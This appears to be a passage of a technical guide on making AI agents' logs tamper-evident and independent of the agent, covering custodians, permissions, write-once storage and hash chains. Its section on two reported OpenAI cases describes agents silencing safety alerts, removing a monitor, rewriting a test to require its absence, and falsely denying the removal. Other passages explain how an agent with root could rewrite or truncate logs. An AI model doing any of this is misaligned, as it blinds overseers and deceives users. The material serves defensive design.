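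The agencies' monitoring advice covers the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. The TechRadar article criticises it for leaving out identity, meaning the accounts, permissions and tokens through which an agent acts on other systems. This criticism is reasonable for an ordinary company that uses agents. The company's identity provider and the services it uses write their logs independently of the agent, and when a vendor hosts the agent, those logs may be the only records the company controls. However, the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable models, and these organisations can usually monitor the model directly.

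An organisation that can maintain only two capture points should probably choose the harness and the receiving service. On the build server, the harness would record the agent's apparent reasons, and the receiving service would provide a reliable account of what changed. A gateway is a sensible third because it sits outside the agent's machine and records refused attempts. Kernel tracing becomes more valuable when the agent can run arbitrary commands, as a coding agent usually can.

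### Joining the records

An investigator has to establish which entries from different systems describe the same action, and timestamps alone are often not enough. If two clocks may differ by up to two seconds in either direction, an entry in one log could match anything in a four-second window of the other. At 20 events a second, that leaves 80 candidates.

A shared identifier removes most of this uncertainty. In the example, the harness labels the deployment request 7720 and sends the number with it. The gateway records the number and passes it on, and the deployment service stores it with the release. An investigator can then search all three logs for 7720. The network sensor cannot read the number inside encrypted traffic, so the investigator still has to match its entry by time, address and amount of data. The kernel entry is also hard to match unless the tracing tool adds its own identifier.

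An identifier from the agent's side is unreliable because an agent with root might omit it or reuse one from an approved request. The gateway should therefore assign its own identifier to each request and record the harness's identifier beside it. The deployment service can then reject a release that lacks a gateway identifier, or at least raise an alert.

Joining records becomes harder when several agents share a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how an agent may summarise or discard the original instructions before passing work to another. The final action then has a valid identity but no reliable connection to what the person approved. Investigators also need all the logs in the chain to survive long enough to be searched together, and companies may use different formats. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine changes to its log-management guidance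 for AI and may develop common practices for tracing how AI systems behave, so a settled standard will take some time.

### When several agents share a credential

Suppose three agents and five engineers share a deployment token. The deployment service correctly records that the token authorised version 4.8.1, but any of the eight could have made the request. The gateway may narrow them down if it checks each agent's identity separately. If the request went directly to the service, the investigator may have only a network address, and several of the eight may use the same machine.

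A shared token also makes it easier to blame the wrong party. An engineer who publishes a faulty release can say that an agent did it, and the service's log will not show otherwise. Cancelling the token after an incident stops all eight at once, which may tempt an organisation to leave the token active during the investigation.

Giving each agent its own credential, ideally a new, short-lived one for each session, solves much of this. The deployment service's log then identifies the agent and the run even if the shared identifier is missing. But an agent with root can use any credential it finds on its machine. If all three agents run on the build server and their tokens are stored in files there, separate tokens provide little more certainty about which agent acted than a shared one.

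Knowing which agent acted is still not enough to identify the person responsible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this the attribution gap, in which a call carries a valid credential but nobody can trace it to a task that a human authorised. The review finds this gap in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform that ties every call to the role an agent runs under, because the role does not identify the person the agent is working for.

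The gap may be common. The review cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The review suggests that about three-quarters of deployments may lack this kind of accountability, but the survey figure does not support that estimate. It is a share of organisations rather than deployments, and an organisation that could trace actions in nine of its ten environments would still fall outside the 28 per cent.

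To close the gap, the system that starts a task has to record who requested it and what they approved, and pass a reference to that record with each call. Some proposed protocols have every agent in the chain sign its part, so that a later reader can check who delegated the task to whom. A signature proves that somebody with the right key approved a step, but not that the engineer who asked for a bug fix also meant the agent to publish version 4.8.1.

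## Moving logs to storage the agent cannot change

An agent with root on the build server can alter or delete log entries written there, so an entry is unprotected until a copy exists somewhere the agent does not control. Entries from the gateway and the deployment service are out of the agent's reach from the start. But most of the day's 576,000 events happen on the build server, so a collector has to send their entries to the log custodian quickly.

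### How forwarding works

The entry for the deployment at 11:36:07, number 187,342, would travel as follows.

1. The collector copies the entry into a buffer, a holding area on the build server's disk, so that a brief network fault does not lose it.
2. The collector opens an encrypted connection to the custodian's server. Each side presents a certificate that lets the other verify its identity.
3. The custodian's server writes the entry to durable storage, which keeps its contents through a crash or a power cut.
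4. The server sends an acknowledgement that it has stored everything up to number 187,342.
5. The collector deletes the acknowledged entries from its buffer.

The server must finish writing each entry before acknowledging it. If it acknowledges an entry and then crashes before finishing the write, the entry could be lost, because the collector may already have deleted its own copy. If an acknowledgement goes missing, the collector sends the entry again, and the server uses the sequence number to discard the duplicate.

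The buffer also has to be large enough for a long interruption. At 2 kilobytes an entry, the build server produces 40 kilobytes of log data a second, so a one-gigabyte buffer would fill in about seven hours.

The certificate shows which machine sent an entry, but not whether the entry is true. An agent with root access could take the collector's key and send false entries in the build server's name. The custodian can limit the damage by giving that key permission only to add entries, and by stamping each entry with its source and arrival time. The agent could then add false entries alongside the real ones, but not replace them.

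Storage can lose entries even when nobody attacks it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how many records were lost when several processes wrote to the same append-only log file at once. With two writers, 9.66 per cent of the records disappeared without warning, and with eight writers, 31.32 per cent did. A custodian that receives entries from many machines could have the same problem, which it can avoid by giving each source its own file or having a single process do all the writing.

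### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between an event and the durable storage of its entry outside the agent's reach. It determines how many entries an agent with root could still change or remove:

events at risk = event rate × time before durable storage

If a system logs 20 events a second and each entry takes 5 seconds to reach storage, 100 entries are at risk at any moment. If the connection fails for ten minutes, the number rises to 12,000.

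Those 100 entries are the most recent, so they matter more to an intruder than a random hundred would. Suppose an agent gains root at 11:36:07. The entries from earlier in the morning are already safe, but the entry that shows how it gained root is still on the machine. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao et al., 2020) showed on Linux that an intruder could remove entries about the intrusion itself before the system had secured them. Earlier schemes for protecting logs had assumed that an entry was secure from the moment of the event. An intruder may need far less than five seconds to remove an entry, so faster forwarding reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

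An organisation can close the window for the few most important events by delaying each action until its log entry is acknowledged. On the build server, the gateway would hold each deployment request until the custodian had acknowledged an entry for it, then pass the request on and record the result in a second entry. If an acknowledgement takes 50 milliseconds, ten deployments a day would add half a second. Doing the same for every event would make the agent take about twice as long, because it would add a full second of waiting to each second of work.

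### Pushing and pulling

In the steps above, the collector pushes entries to the custodian. The custodian could instead pull them by connecting to each machine at intervals and copying any new entries.

| | Collector pushes | Custodian pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds or less | Up to the interval between visits; at 60 seconds, 1,200 events |
| Credential on the build server | A key that can add entries to storage | None for the storage system |
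| Credential held by the custodian | None for the build server | A key that can read logs on every machine it visits |
| Main danger | An intruder on the build server sends false entries or floods the storage | An intruder at the custodian gains a way into many machines |

Pushing suits the build server because the agent could alter entries while they wait there. Pulling is reasonable for the deployment service, where the agent cannot alter waiting entries. It is often the only choice when another company runs the service and offers its logs for download. A custodian that pulls should use a credential that can only read the log.

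### Degrees of independence

The protection the custodian provides depends on what it shares with the agent. Each separation in the table is assumed to add to the ones above it.

| Separation | Threat it stops | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Process, under its own user account | An agent with ordinary permissions edits the log file | An agent with root on the build server |
| Machine | An agent with root on the build server changes stored entries | A credential that controls both machines |
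| Cloud account | Somebody misuses an administrator's credential for the account where the agent works | A person who administers both accounts |
| Administrator | One engineer changes both the agent and its log | Two people who cooperate, or a manager over both |
| Organisation | A company rewrites its own record | The company withholds entries before sending them |

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US government's main catalogue of security controls, covers several of these steps under AU-9, its control for protecting logs. One optional enhancement, AU-9(2), is to store audit records on a physically different system or component from the one being audited, so that an intruder who takes over the audited system does not also compromise the records. A second virtual machine on the same physical computer would not meet this requirement.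 Another enhancement, AU-9(7), is to store the records on a machine running a different operating system, so that an attacker cannot use a single flaw against both machines.

NIST requires AU-9 for systems at every impact level, but AU-9(2) only for high-impact systems. An organisation could therefore meet AU-9 while keeping a coding agent's log on the agent's own machine, if it restricted access there, but this would be a poor choice for an agent with root access.

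Moving the log to a separate cloud account helps because cloud providers keep accounts separate, each with its own administrators. An administrator credential for the build server's account lets its holder delete any machine in that account, including one that stores logs, but gives no power over the custodian's account unless somebody grants it. Companies often undo this separation by accident, for example by letting one sign-on system or one automated script administer both accounts.

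In another control, AC-5 on separation of duties, NIST advises that the staff who administer access permissions should not also administer audit functions. An engineer who controlled both could, without an accomplice, grant an agent access to the log, let it delete an entry and then remove the record of the grant.

Separation of duties is harder to apply between agents. According to an industry analysis that Jing cites, it works for people because they cannot approve their own requests, whereas agents can do so by routing a request through one another. Two agents that the same operator starts and that can send each other instructions are therefore a weak substitute for two administrators. Jing did not test agents that collude.

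Storing logs in a separate cloud account with a different administrator is probably the sensible minimum for most companies. This stops an agent with full control of its own environment from changing the logs, and it costs little compared with hiring an outside custodian. A company whose own conduct may come into question, as OpenAI's did in July, also needs an outside custodian.

### Who may do what

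Independence is useful only if the permissions enforce it. In the following table, "operator" means the team that runs the build agent, and "configuration" means the settings that control which events the collector records and where it sends them.

| Operation | Agent | Operator | Collector | Custodian | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Only by acting; others write the entry | No | Yes | Entries about its own administration | No |
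| Read | Filtered copy | Entries for its own agents | Its own buffer | Yes, with each access logged | Yes, for the case in hand |
| Alter | No | No | No | No | No |
| Delete | No | No | Acknowledged entries in its buffer | After the retention period | No |
| Change retention | No | May request | No | May lengthen; needs a second person to shorten it for new entries | May request a hold |
| Change configuration | No | May propose | No | Yes, with a second person | No |
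| Stop logging | No | No, but may stop the agent | No | Yes, with a second person | No |

Nobody, including the custodian, may alter an entry. If an entry is wrong, the custodian adds a correction that refers to it, and readers can see both. The operator may stop the agent at any time but may not stop its log, since otherwise an engineer could leave the agent running unrecorded.

NIST includes several of these restrictions among the enhancements to AU-9. One allows only a subset of privileged users to manage logging, another limits some of those users to read-only access, and a third requires two people to authorise deleting or moving audit information. Open Security Architecture, which tracks changes between editions, notes that the current edition also added a requirement to alert named people when someone accesses, changes or deletes audit information without authorisation.

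On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies. The guidance recommends isolating agents in enclaves, meaning closed-off parts of a system, "with no write access to logs". It also recommends holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

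The second recommendation matters even when an agent has no write access to the logs, because the agent can ask another system to delete them, and some agents have a legitimate reason to ask. In the agencies' example of a patching agent that cleans up firewall logs, a review would have paused the deletion while the patch went ahead. The reviewer would need to see which logs would be deleted and who had made the request, because a request to "clean up old logs" sounds harmless.

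The agencies give each of these recommendations a single line and do not explain how to implement it. They also want several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. They warn that agents' logs are often large and repetitive, which makes useful information hard to find.

### Locks that nobody can lift

The permission table doesn't protect against an administrator of the storage system, who could delete entries or give an agent permission to delete them. With write-once storage, anyone with permission can add an object, such as a file of log entries, but the system prevents everyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting it for a set period.

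NIST's oldest examples of such storage are recordable CDs and DVDs, which a computer can write once and then only read. Under AU-9(1), an organisation writes its audit trail to media of this kind. *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information* excludes USB drives and tape cartridges with a write-protection switch, because anyone who can flip the switch can write to them again. It also states that AU-9(1) does not apply to records before they reach the audit trail, so write-once media do not protect records during that exposure window.

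Object Lock, a feature of Amazon's S3 storage service, makes a similar distinction in software through two modes. In governance mode, ordinary users cannot delete a locked object, but an administrator with a special permission can lift the lock. In compliance mode, not even the account's most powerful user can lift the lock or shorten the period before it expires. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends compliance mode for audit trails that regulators may rely on.

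Governance mode protects against accidents and against an agent without an administrator's credential. It gives little protection against a dishonest administrator or an agent that has obtained permission to bypass the lock. Compliance mode stops both, but closing the cloud account would still destroy the objects in it, which is another reason to keep the storage in an account the operator does not control. An investigator should also read the locked version of each object, because a newer version may have been saved under the same name.

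A lock that nobody can lift also preserves mistakes. If a working credential reaches locked storage, the custodian cannot remove it, so the organisation has to cancel it. Personal data cannot be removed either, even though people may have a legal right to have it deleted. If someone accidentally sets too long a retention period, the organisation has to keep the logs until it expires.

AWS suggests keeping compliance logs for one to seven years, depending on the rules that apply. At 2 kilobytes an entry, the build server's logs would take up about 420 gigabytes a year, which most companies can afford to store. A company could reasonably test new settings in governance mode with a short retention period, then switch to compliance mode once redaction works reliably.

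### Control without access to the log

An agent that cannot change stored log entries may still control future ones by editing the code that creates entries, the configuration that selects them, or the identity under which events appear.

The build agent has all three opportunities in its ordinary work. A bug fix can remove the line of code that logs refunds in the billing software. If the collector's settings are in the repository that the agent edits, the agent can drop a category of events while tidying the settings file. And if the agent can create service accounts, it can run programs under a new name that no alert covers. In each case the agent has permission to make the change, the stored log remains intact, and the missing events never reach it.

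Permission tables tend to hide this because they list only direct permissions. To find an agent's effective permissions, a designer can start with everything it may change directly, add whatever those things may change, and repeat until the list stops growing. For the build agent the chain might run like this:

1. The agent may edit the deployment script.
2. The deployment script runs under an account that may change cloud settings.
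3. The cloud settings determine which events the collector forwards.

The agent can therefore change what the collector forwards, even though the permission table lists "No" for the agent. The designer has to block this indirect access, for instance by removing that account's permission to change log settings.

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a related problem, in which a program with broad permissions misuses them on behalf of somebody who lacks them. The deployment account's credential would be valid for every change to log settings, so the system has to check that the custodian approved the change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends checking every action for approval by the right person.

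NIST's definition of audit information includes log settings as well as the records, so an organisation that follows AU-9 should protect the collector's configuration as strictly as the log. Many organisations will not read AU-9 that way, because engineers usually own the settings files and a security team owns the logs.

Approval must also apply to the exact change that takes effect. In the first version of Jing's system, a policy check approved a description of the intended action but did not verify the file that would run, so an attacker could obtain approval and then swap the file before it ran. Jing corrected this by tying each approval to a fingerprint of the file. A later version blocked only 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse an old approval, until Jing made each approval valid for a single use. Jing found four defects of this kind, all by running attacks rather than by reviewing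 the design, which is a good reason to test log permissions by attacking them.

### Two cases at OpenAI in October 2026

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened internal misalignment monitors during routine programming work. These monitors look for signs that an agent is acting against its instructions. Neither agent deleted stored records. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, written for outside developers, describes a version that reviews a model's reasoning and actions while the model works and can stop a conversation.

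Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account of the cases. In the first, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employees' Slack comments and told it not to post anything on Slack while searching. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a Czech report, adds that 82 messages later, while repairing the evaluation software, the agent applied that instruction to automatic safety alerts.

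The agent had at first decided that the instruction did not cover alerts. A subagent, to which it had delegated part of the job, agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision and ordered the alerts off. The subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists and allowed results to be saved only if alerts were suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

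In the second case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program's design from a reference version that had no monitor. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the program's monitor. When Astra passed the work to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to a requirement to monitor "as appropriate" to the reference code. Astra and the subagent then took that as permission to remove the monitor, and they replaced a test that checked for it with one that required its absence.

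Astra reported the work as finished without mentioning the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed a monitor, Astra denied doing so. The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it* quotes part of the reply: "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it." Astra may have included the word "enabled" to make the denial technically true, but OpenAI calls the statement false. Most reports date this case to 6 October, although The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) gives that as the date it was discovered.

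Different parts of the pipeline failed in the two cases. On 3 October, capture and storage worked but alerting failed, so write-once storage would have preserved every finding, but nobody would have been prompted to read them. In Astra's case, the change removed capture, so a custodian would have had nothing to store. In both cases, the agent could edit the settings or code that monitoring depended on. Astra could also change the test that should have caught the removal, whereas a test under the custodian's control would have failed and drawn attention to it.

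The subagent's objection on 3 October had no effect either, because the agent directing it could overrule it. Warnings from subordinate agents are therefore a poor safeguard, though they are useful as evidence afterwards.

Instructions to the model were not enough in the second case, and Jing's experiments suggest that this is common. Jing told three commercial models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked them to judge a series of proposed actions. They permitted 78.1 per cent of the dangerous ones. Because the models were judging actions rather than doing real work, the figure does not predict how often an agent would disable a monitor.

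### What OpenAI does not know

OpenAI told reporters that it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for why the agents acted as they did. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), it is considering whether the models followed instructions too zealously or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

The published details fit either explanation. Both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring, so they did not overlook it. Each also had an ordinary instruction that it could stretch to cover removing the monitoring. An agent that wanted to escape monitoring might look for such an instruction, but an agent that reads every instruction too broadly would also remove the monitoring.

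OpenAI plans to test this by running paired evaluations, rerunning the agents from the same point, and examining the models' internal activity. A paired evaluation could, for example, give an agent the same copying task twice, once with a monitor missing from the reference version and once with an unrelated component missing. If agents removed the monitor much more often than the unrelated component, evasion would become the more likely explanation.

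All of these details come from OpenAI, and no outside investigator has reported on the cases. OpenAI did not rate either case at its highest level of severity, and no automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent that was itself still monitored started new software with monitoring switched off. Nobody outside the company can tell how often this happens without knowing how many comparable tasks went normally.

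Where a monitor runs seems to matter a great deal. SMARTmania reports that agents struggle to switch off the monitoring of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, because it runs in the service that handles requests to the model, which the agent cannot reach. Starting an unmonitored evaluation is easier, partly because OpenAI does not require monitoring for weaker models. An organisation that builds its own agents can copy this arrangement by capturing logs in the harness or gateway and keeping both out of the agent's repositories.

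OpenAI has since instructed Auto-Review, an automated reviewer that it requires for internal use of Codex, to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for how each category of work is monitored, and to automatically terminate any work that does not meet that requirement. The second measure looks stronger, because OpenAI had already expected the reviewer to block attempts to get round security measures. The reviewer also has to recognise a harmful change among many harmless ones, while a check at launch only has to establish whether the new software is monitored.

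### Does this only move the trust?

An independent custodian solves only part of the problem, because everyone now has to trust the custodian. A custodian can lose entries, sell them, or delete them under pressure, and giving another party a copy of private data creates a new risk.

When a separate custodian holds the logs, a false record usually requires two failures. Suppose that in a given incident the operator's staff and the custodian each have a one in a hundred chance of falsifying the log. If the two risks are independent, the chance of both happening is one in ten thousand. In practice they are rarely independent, and a shared administrator, sign-on system or chief executive could raise the chance to nearly one in a hundred.

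The custodian also requires less trust than the operator did. It has no deadline that an inconvenient entry might threaten, and a compliance-mode lock prevents it from deleting entries early. A hash chain, in which each entry carries a value calculated from all the entries before it, can let outsiders check whether the custodian has changed anything. These measures don't help if the operator never sends an entry, so someone still needs to compare the custodian's records with those of the receiving service.

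### Debugging without write access

Agents that need logs to do their jobs can read a copy. A coding agent, for example, will struggle to repair a failed test if it can't see why the test failed, but it only needs to read the log, not change it. If the agent edits or deletes its copy, it makes its own work harder but doesn't affect the original.

The copy should contain what the task requires, such as compiler errors, test results and the agent's own recent tool calls. The filter should remove credentials, other users' data and the rules that trigger alerts, but not so much that the agent looks for another way to reach the full log. AWS recommends keeping debugging logs separately for 7 to 14 days, which suits this copy because a coding agent seldom needs old test output.

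Letting an agent read the copied log is also risky, because the log can contain a prompt injection and the agent can learn what its operator records.

The objection is strongest for agents whose job is to repair the logging system, like the Sol agent on 3 October, because they have to change the code and settings that produce the log. Such an agent can work on a test copy of the system and submit its changes for the custodian to review and install. Repairs will take longer, and a human reviewer may approve a long and mostly harmless change without noticing that it empties a list of recipients.

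## Using cryptography to detect changed or missing entries

Even when logs are sent to a custodian, an agent with root can alter the hundred or so entries that have not yet left the build server, and the custodian can alter anything that write-once storage does not yet protect. Cryptography can let someone else detect these changes afterwards, but it cannot prevent them.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, like the package fingerprint in the deployment example. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result.

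A separate hash beside each entry would protect little, because an intruder could delete an entry along with its hash. A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ e(i))

Here e(i) is entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The starting value h(0) can be a string of zeros. Each hash depends on its own entry and every earlier one. The four entries below have made-up hashes, shortened to four characters.

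| i | Entry e(i) | Stored hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11:33:50, test run starts | 3b7e |
| 2 | 11:34:20, test run ends, 1 test failed | c05d |
| 3 | 11:36:07, deploy billing 4.8.1 | 91aa |
| 4 | 11:36:09, deployment succeeded | 6f12 |

Suppose the agent changes entry 2 to "0 tests failed". A checking program recomputes each hash from the entry and the stored hash before it. For entry 2 it gets 48d0 instead of the stored c05d, so the check fails. The checks on entries 3 and 4 still pass because they use the stored hashes c05d and 91aa, which the agent didn't change. The agent can make all the checks pass by replacing the hashes too.

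| What the agent changes | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Last hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | 6f12 |
| Entry 2 and its hash | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 6f12 |
| Entry 2 and every hash from there on | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 2c9b |

In the last row, the agent has rewritten the chain, and every check passes. Rewriting it requires no secret and very little time, since anyone can compute a hash. The only remaining sign is that the last hash used to be 6f12, which can reveal the change only if someone recorded that value where the agent could not alter it.

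Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026) tested a hash chain in a prototype recorder for AI agents. They edited or deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and the chain exposed the change at nine of them. It missed the change to the last event because, in their design, each event stores the hash of the one before it, and no later event stored the hash of the last. The 90 per cent detection rate therefore depends on the positions they chose. They also left the later hashes unchanged, so the test does not show whether the chain would expose an intruder who rewrites it.

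A chain also needs an exact rule for turning an entry into bytes. Two programs may write the same JSON entry with its fields in different orders, and the hashes will then differ even though nobody has tampered with the entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid these false alarms with a binary format that allows only one way to write each entry. They also send all events through a single writer, because a chain needs one order even when several tools run at once.

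### Keys that the server erases

A message authentication code (MAC) combines data with a secret key to produce a short tag that nobody can forge without the key. If the build server tagged each hash, an intruder would need the key to rewrite the chain undetected. But an agent with root access can read the key from the server's memory and use it to tag a false history.

The remedy is to change the key after every entry. This provides forward integrity, which means that entries from before a break-in stay protected even if the intruder obtains the current key. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* credits Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining the term in a 1997 report. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes a method that takes little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier entries. Another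 version of their paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps, which on the build server would run roughly as follows.

1. The build server and the custodian agree on a secret starting key, A(0).
2. For each entry, the server extends the hash chain and computes a tag, z(i) = MAC(A(i), h(i)).
3. The server computes the next key, A(i+1) = H(A(i)).
4. The server erases A(i).

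The custodian keeps A(0), so it can derive every later key and check every tag. The agent cannot derive earlier keys from a later one, because nobody can feasibly reverse a hash function. If it gains root just after the server has tagged entry 187,342 and erased that entry's key, it finds only the key for entry 187,343.

| What the agent tries after the break-in | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Alter or reorder earlier entries | The custodian finds tags that do not match |
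| Delete an earlier entry from the middle | The tags on the entries after it no longer match |
| Delete the last entries before the break-in | The custodian may not notice |
| Read earlier entries | This fails if the server encrypted each entry with a key that it has since erased |
| Write false entries from now on | This succeeds, and the tags are valid |
| Delete the whole log | This succeeds, but the custodian knows that a log should exist |

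The scheme works only if the server actually erases each key. Virtual machines make this harder, because administrators often save snapshots of a machine's memory. Anyone who obtains a snapshot from 9:00 can derive every key the server used after 9:00. An organisation therefore has to keep snapshots away from the agent or start a new log with a new key after taking one.

Schneier and Kelsey say that a machine with a fast and reliable connection to a trusted one should send each entry there at once rather than use their method. The build server has such a connection, so forward integrity protects only the entries in its exposure window. It would be much more useful for an agent that works offline for hours on a laptop.

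A reader also has to check every tag, which is easy to get wrong. Schneier and Kelsey treated a valid tag on one link of the chain as essentially covering all earlier entries. Ma and Tsudik found a case where this fails. After breaking in, an intruder alters recent entries, recomputes the hashes and tags the newest entry with the current key. The older tags no longer match, but a reader who checks only the newest one will accept the log. The custodian finds the problem when it receives the full log and checks each tag, which could be much later.

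Another weakness of MACs is that anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. The custodian could use the starting key, A(0), to tag an entirely false log. Ma and Tsudik partly address this with two sets of tags made from different starting keys. An auditor receives one key and a trusted server keeps the other, so the auditor cannot forge a log that the server would accept. Digital signatures avoid this weakness because anyone can check them with a public key that cannot create them.

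### Tagging entries quickly enough

Forward integrity protects an entry only after the server has tagged it. Paccagnella and colleagues showed on Linux that an intruder can tamper with entries still waiting to be tagged. The server therefore has to tag each entry as part of recording the event, which can slow the machine so much that the logger drops events.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, tried to solve this with Nitro, a logger that uses eBPF to tag entries inside the Linux kernel. Each processor core has its own key and tags its own events, so cores don't wait for one another. Nitro also shrinks the entries, so there is less data to tag. In a simulated mail server, its average entry took 24 bytes, compared with 850 for Linux's standard audit tool.

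Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests, each 30 times, on a virtual machine with 36 cores. They compared Nitro with QuickLog2, which they considered the best earlier tamper-evident logger, and with eAudit, a fast logger without cryptographic protection. They also added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit without redesigning it.

| Logger | Cryptographic tags | Share of log data lost | Lost while compiling the Linux kernel |
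|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% | 31% |
| eAudit with tags added | Yes | 10–52% | 10% |
| eAudit | No | 0–5% | 0% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2.2% | 0% |

Compiling the kernel is the test most like the build server's work. QuickLog2 would protect the integrity of the remaining 69 per cent of that log, but the record of the unauthorised deployment could be in the missing 31 per cent. Nitro also performed 10 to 25 times better than existing loggers in the stress tests, and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary programs such as a web browser. Nitro's developers ran all the comparisons themselves, though they have published the code and benchmarks.

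The poor result for eAudit with added tags suggests that an organisation should not expect a busy logger to perform as well once cryptography is added. Almost any of these designs should cope with 20 events a second, but performance becomes a problem when an organisation records every request to the kernel from a machine running many programs at once.

A variant, Nitro-R, reduced the runtime overhead by a further 34 per cent on average by dropping repeated events before tagging them. This is sensible for a program that reads the same file a thousand times. But an auditor cannot use the tags to check that the dropped events were repeats, so it would be unwise to drop any record of the deployment token being used.

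### Cutting off the end

The last entries in a log are the easiest to remove without detection, and they are also the most likely to describe a break-in. If the agent deletes entries 187,338 to 187,342, the remaining log is still a valid chain with valid tags, ending at 187,337. Ma and Tsudik point out that neither the Bellare–Yee scheme nor the Schneier–Kelsey scheme detects such deletions for entries still on the machine.

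Sequence numbers alone don't reveal that entries were removed from the end of a log, because the remaining numbers have no gap. Somebody also has to know the highest number reached. For example, a custodian who had already acknowledged entry 187,342 could tell that a log ending five entries earlier was incomplete.

In the Schneier–Kelsey scheme, when a session ends normally, the server writes a closing record and then erases its last key. An intruder who arrives later cannot shorten the log and add a new closing record, because the new record's tag would need an erased key. An intruder who arrives before the session closes can still cut off recent entries, but cannot put a valid closing record in their place. The log then looks unfinished, and the custodian has to find out whether the server crashed or somebody shortened the log.

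*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a closing record for AI agents that contains the number of records and a hash covering the whole session. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and is not itself a standard. Its "Standards Track" label describes what Sharif hopes it will become. The draft is dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027 unless somebody replaces it, and carries the IETF's usual notice that it may be cited only as "work in progress".

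The draft's closing record is weaker than the one in the Schneier–Kelsey scheme. The draft's hash chain uses no secret key, and signatures are optional. Even when records are signed, the draft doesn't require a new key for each one, so an agent that obtains the signing key could shorten the log, then write and sign a new closing record with the correct count. Sharif recommends storing the session hash in a separate append-only system, which would expose the change if the original closing record had already been sent there. The draft also recommends that at higher trust levels a component independent of the agent should write the records and sign them with its own key. Without these two measures, the chain mainly detects accidents and careless tampering.

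Sharif also suggests that when a session ends without a closing record, the monitoring system should add one that gives crash recovery as the cause. This is risky because an agent could cut off the end of its log and stop, and the monitoring system would record the gap as a crash. The added record should list the cause as unknown until somebody has investigated.

Nitro deals with the problem differently, by keeping a running total of all the tags:

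T(i) = T(i−1) ⊕ MAC(K(i), e(i))

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, an operation that combines two strings of bits so that anyone who knows one of them can remove it from the result. To make a log missing its last five entries look complete, the agent would have to remove those entries' tags from the total. It cannot compute those tags because Nitro has erased the keys. Ma and Tsudik had earlier proposed a similar way of combining tags.

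An agent with an old copy of the total could delete every later entry undetected, because the old total would match the shortened log. According to Zhao and colleagues, KennyLoggings, an earlier system, has this weakness because it stores its tags unencrypted beside the log. QuickLog2 is safer because it keeps only the latest total, but a single changed entry makes the whole batch fail, and an auditor can't tell where the change is. Nitro periodically saves an encrypted copy of the total, so an auditor can find the last copy that matches and trust the entries up to that point. This is useful when most of a damaged log is still intact.

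The simplest protection for the build server is an external checkpoint, a copy of the latest sequence number and hash held by someone else. If the server sends one every minute, a later reader can detect any change to entries before the last checkpoint, and at most 1,200 entries come after it. Checkpoints would also expose the rewritten chain in the example above, because the outside copy would still have 6f12. Schneier and Kelsey describe how two machines can hold checkpoints for each other by each recording the other's latest hash in its own log, so that anyone who wants to rewrite one log has to rewrite both. The build server and the gateway could do this, provided that no single administrator controls them both.

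### Merkle trees

A chain is inconvenient when an auditor wants to check a single entry. To confirm that entry 187,342 belongs to a log of 576,000 whose last hash the auditor trusts, a program has to rebuild the chain from that entry to the end. The program needs the 388,658 entries that follow, which take up about 777 megabytes at 2 kilobytes each. This also shows the auditor much private material that has nothing to do with the deployment.

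Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, considered a log whose keeper nobody trusts. The keeper must be able to prove to auditors that each event is still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. They used a form of Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the tree has three more hashes:

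P = H(a ‖ b), Q = H(c ‖ d), root = H(P ‖ Q)
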